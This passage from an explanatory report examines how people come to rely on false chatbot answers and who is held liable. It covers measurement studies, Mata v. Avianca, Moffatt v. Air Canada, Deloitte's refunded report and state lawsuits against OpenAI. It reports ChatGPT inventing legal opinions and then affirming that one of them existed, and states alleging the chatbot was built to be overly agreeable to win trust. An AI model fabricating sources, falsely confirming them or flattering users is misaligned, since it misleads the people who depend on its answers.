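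The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured overreliance by the extent to which these errors appeared in people's final work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, pauses of three seconds or more, and switches to another window.

Liu and colleagues used software that groups similar sequences of actions and found five patterns linked to overreliance. People who accepted few of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and often edited text after pasting it. Those who accepted many tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections at once and keep going back to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated over a false answer and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted it.

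A company can't yet use these patterns to identify which of its users are being misled. Participants had to use the chatbot, and the researchers set time limits meant to make its help necessary, which probably encouraged copying. The study also shows only a correlation between the behaviour and the errors. Someone short of time might copy more and miss more mistakes without the copying causing them to miss any. Copying a whole section is also reasonable when the answer is right.

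Companies that run chatbots can record whole conversations, and could count how often users question an answer, ask for a source or correct a mistake. Follow-up questions would look like scrutiny in such a count, but the reply comes from the same system as the first answer, and it removed doubts that some of Liu's participants should have kept. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use of chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, reported by 42 percent of users, and 33 percent had asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was.

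Corrections are a misleading measure of trust because a user usually has to know the right answer already, or find it elsewhere, to correct a chatbot. Corrections will therefore be most common on subjects where people least need the chatbot's help. A user who writes nothing more may have believed the answer, given up on it or gone to check it.

### Joining logs, accuracy and outcomes

In a hypothetical case, three Arizona voters ask a chatbot about the deadline for confirming a ballot signature and get the old rule of five business days. The first believes it, the second phones the election office and learns the right date, and the third opens a link to an outdated article and is reassured. In a browser log, the first two look the same because neither clicked on anything, and the third looks the most careful. In a survey a month later, the second and third would both truthfully say that they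 had checked.

To tell these voters apart, researchers would need to combine several kinds of record. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs, which would reveal some false claims about checking. The logs would also need to include the exact answer each person saw, since chatbots and search pages change within weeks. Experts would then have to judge whether a sample of those answers was right, without knowing what the users did with them. Researchers would need all of this to calculate overreliance and underreliance in everyday use, as experimenters do in the laboratory.

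Such a study would have to be large, because wrong answers are fairly rare. To estimate the share of wrong answers that people accept to within 5 percentage points (with 95 percent confidence), researchers need up to

0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 384 wrong answers

To find 384 wrong answers from a chatbot with accuracy a, researchers must check about 384/(1 − a) answers. That is about 2,700 answers at the 14 percent error rate that testers found for voting logistics, and about 38,000 at a 1 percent error rate. They need even more if many of the answers come from the same few people, because those people's habits would then count too heavily.

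Even this wouldn't show what people believed before they asked or whether they checked by phone. Researchers could ask users a short question after a small random share of answers, but asking might change what they were trying to measure, as it did for the people who lost trust while answering Ryser's questionnaire. They could detect this by comparing the later behaviour of users who were and weren't asked. Researchers would also need users' consent to read private conversations, and the users who consent may not be typical. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 26 percent of people who used chatbots for health said they would be not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information even with the chatbot.

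What happened after a conversation is the hardest thing to record. Users could report how a purchase or a recipe turned out. But a voter whose ballot didn't count may never find out, so researchers would have to get that from county records and match it to a conversation from weeks before.

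## Cases where people relied on false AI output, and who answered for it

Court records sometimes include the question a person typed, the false answer, what the person did with it and what harm followed. Surveys and browsing logs lack these details, but court records cover only the few errors that end in a dispute.

### Invented opinions in a New York court

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT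 from the press and his family, and assumed it was a kind of "super search engine".

According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue" that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. That prompt asked for only one side of the question. ChatGPT supplied the argument without citing any cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals court decision from 2019.

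Schwartz later said the opinions had seemed reliable because they had case names, judges from the right courts, detailed facts and legal analysis that sounded authentic. Castel called the analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The opinion starts with a claim over one man's death, turns into a claim by another man who couldn't board an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. But Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote his brief, and he didn't know this area of law.

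Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's database but couldn't find *Varghese*. Castel couldn't tell whether he made these searches before writing the brief or before preparing copies of the cases for the court. Schwartz supposed that *Varghese* might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified.

If that was true, the failed search could teach him very little. Suppose that a search finds a real published opinion 95 times in 100 and never finds an invented one. Then

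odds that the case is real after a failed search = odds before × 0.05 / 1

Someone who was 90 percent sure that the case was real should now be only 31 percent sure, while someone who was 99 percent sure should still be 83 percent sure. A person who is certain that ChatGPT can't invent cases will remain certain however many searches fail.

Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but didn't look up any of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his work. Hardwig's chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence, but nobody in this case had it.

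Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The lawyers who filed the brief admitted what had happened only on May 25, nearly three months after filing it, when Castel was already considering sanctions.

Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. The evidence that this answer fooled him is poor, because he gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked before relying on the case in court. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel counted these shifting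 explanations as evidence of bad faith. Under either account, asking ChatGPT failed as a check, because it confirmed a case it had invented.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them write to their client and to every judge falsely named as an author of the invented opinions. He didn't order an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". The penalty was for bad faith, and Castel wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the mistake when others first questioned the citations.

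### How many such filings courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about false material from AI. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think this was very many, all things considered.

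Most of the people involved are probably not lawyers. Of the 50 latest entries in a May 2026 copy of the database, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. The database lists monetary penalties for 9 of the lawyers, from $1,000 to $17,200, and for none of the people representing themselves, most of whom got a warning. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64 percent of his British entries as people without a lawyer and 18 percent as lawyers or their firms. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that it can't show which group makes more errors.

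Robert reports that the number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, but part of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. In late December 2025, the database had only 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin found about 230 of the older cases after 2025 ended. These raised the earlier total by a third, which is more than the 19 percent drop between the first and third quarters of 2026.

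Courts now assume that lawyers know about the problem. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite years of news stories, training and warnings from judges. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a brief with several invented citations and for evasive answers when asked about them. As in Mata's case, the penalty reflected both the error and the lawyer's conduct afterward.

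Some penalties are much larger. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The judge had already ended the case as a sanction, a serious consequence for a client who may never have used the AI. Errors also get into the decisions of judges and arbitrators. Charlotin's database includes a Quebec arbitrator's award that a court annulled in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that don't exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI in that case.

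The errors are also becoming harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching a database, but has to read the opinion to expose an invented quotation from a real case. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 but didn't penalise the firm, which already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff.

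### A chatbot on an airline's website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot incorrectly wrote that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the date of the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to a page saying the airline didn't accept claims after travel.

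Moffatt had good reason to believe the chatbot, because it was on the airline's website and was answering a question about the airline's own fares. Moffatt seems not to have read the linked page, but did phone the airline and learn that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when customers had to apply. The call was a sensible way to check the price, but it did not reveal the chatbot's error.

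The mistake came to light when Air Canada refused Moffatt's refund application. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for all of it.

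To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had told the customer something untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that the customer had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this had caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five points. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

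Opening the link would still have been worthwhile. If the chatbot was wrong one time in ten and the linked page would reveal nine in ten of those errors, a minute spent reading it would have saved about $59 on average (0.1 × 0.9 × $650.88). The legal question, though, is who should bear the loss if the customer doesn't look. Here the tribunal could name a party responsible for the chatbot's claim, which Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's claims require.

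The decision contains little about language models in particular, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Other businesses have since faced similar trouble over chatbots that invent company policies, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

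### Invented references in a paid report

In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to an Australian government department, the Associated Press reported. The report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare. It cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

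Officials had good reason to think that a firm as large as Deloitte had read what it cited, and the department published the report. Christopher Rudge, who studies welfare law at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it credited another Sydney academic with a book he had never heard of. He knew her field well enough to find the title absurd, but most readers would have taken the reference as a sign of careful research. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed, so Deloitte mainly lost part of its fee and some of its reputation.

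*A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes how a report about AI from the large accounting firm KPMG contained many AI hallucinations.

### Suits against developers

In these cases, the lawyers answered for what they filed, Air Canada for what it told a customer, and the consulting firm for what it sold. Air Canada may have built the AI it used, but the others had not, and no outside developer had to pay. American states are now trying to hold a developer responsible.

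Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They are seeking penalties, damages and court orders to change the product.

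The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so much of their case concerns OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT, as well as ChatGPT's output to users. Relying on the company's statements partly avoids the question of whether a machine can make a claim, because people made those statements. But most of the alleged harms are not simple factual errors, so a victory for the states might do little for someone who got a wrong date from ChatGPT.

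OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The allegations may also be partly out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that the current version isn't clearly less dangerous.

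Courts have ruled on some defamation claims over false statements by AI models, with mixed results. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist doubted the claim, soon found it was false and didn't publish it. The judge held that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned that it could be inaccurate. She also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered a loss. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small warning icon didn't reduce readers' trust, so warnings may do more to protect a company from liability than to protect its users from errors.

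A Munich court took a stricter view in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The court temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike ordinary search results, because they made connections that none of the linked sources contained (Moody, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). Google is contesting the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

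In the United States, Google failed in July 2026 to get a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling only allows the case to continue. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses how Starbuck might use what Google's own chatbot allegedly revealed about the company to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This argument is awkward because the court would have to believe what the chatbot said about Google in a case about the chatbot's false statements.

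The table compares the three kinds of liability.

| Who answers | Example | Main legal question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Schwartz and LoDuca | Did they honestly check what they gave the court? | $5,000 penalty, shared with their firm |
| Company that deploys a chatbot | Air Canada | Did it take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate? | C$812.02 to the customer |
| Developer, sued by a state | OpenAI | Did it mislead consumers about its product? | Undecided |
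| Developer, sued by the subject of a false statement | OpenAI, Google | Is the statement the company's own, and was the company at fault? | One win for OpenAI, one injunction against Google, one case continuing |

Google both develops and deploys its search summaries, so the categories can overlap. None of these decisions compensated a reader for believing a false answer from a general-purpose chatbot. Walters, Starbuck and the German publishers complained about what the AI wrote about them. A voter who missed the chance to vote because such a chatbot gave the wrong deadline would have a harder case than Moffatt, because no election office would have put the chatbot on its website.

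### What the known cases leave out

These cases show that training and experience don't reliably protect people from false AI output. They also include details that a laboratory study would be unlikely to produce, such as Schwartz's explanation for why his search found nothing. But people facing a penalty have reason to give flattering accounts of what they did. Schwartz changed his account of when he had questioned ChatGPT, and one lawyer in Charlotin's database blamed computer viruses for his invented citations.

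The cases can't show how often such errors happen, because people hear only about the ones that somebody caught:

known cases = all filings with false AI material × P(someone notices) × P(the court writes about it) × P(the database includes it)

Charlotin's 2,334 cases would represent about 3,200 filings if each of these three probabilities were 0.9, and about 18,700 if each were 0.5. Nobody knows the real values. The count may also rise only because more people are checking, or fall because the errors are harder to see. The database also doesn't record how many lawyers used AI and filed accurate briefs.

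Courts are an unusually good place to catch false citations because the other side has a paid lawyer with a reason to look for mistakes. Most people who read a chatbot's answer have no opponent to check it for them. The protection in court can weaken when both sides use AI. In June 2026, a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used it (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

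A better way to estimate how many errors go unnoticed is to check everything, including material that nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models became popular, reaching 146,932 in 2025 alone by a conservative estimate. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. An audit on this scale is possible because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and software can search for it. There is no comparable way to search millions of private conversations for an expired deadline or a wrong dose.
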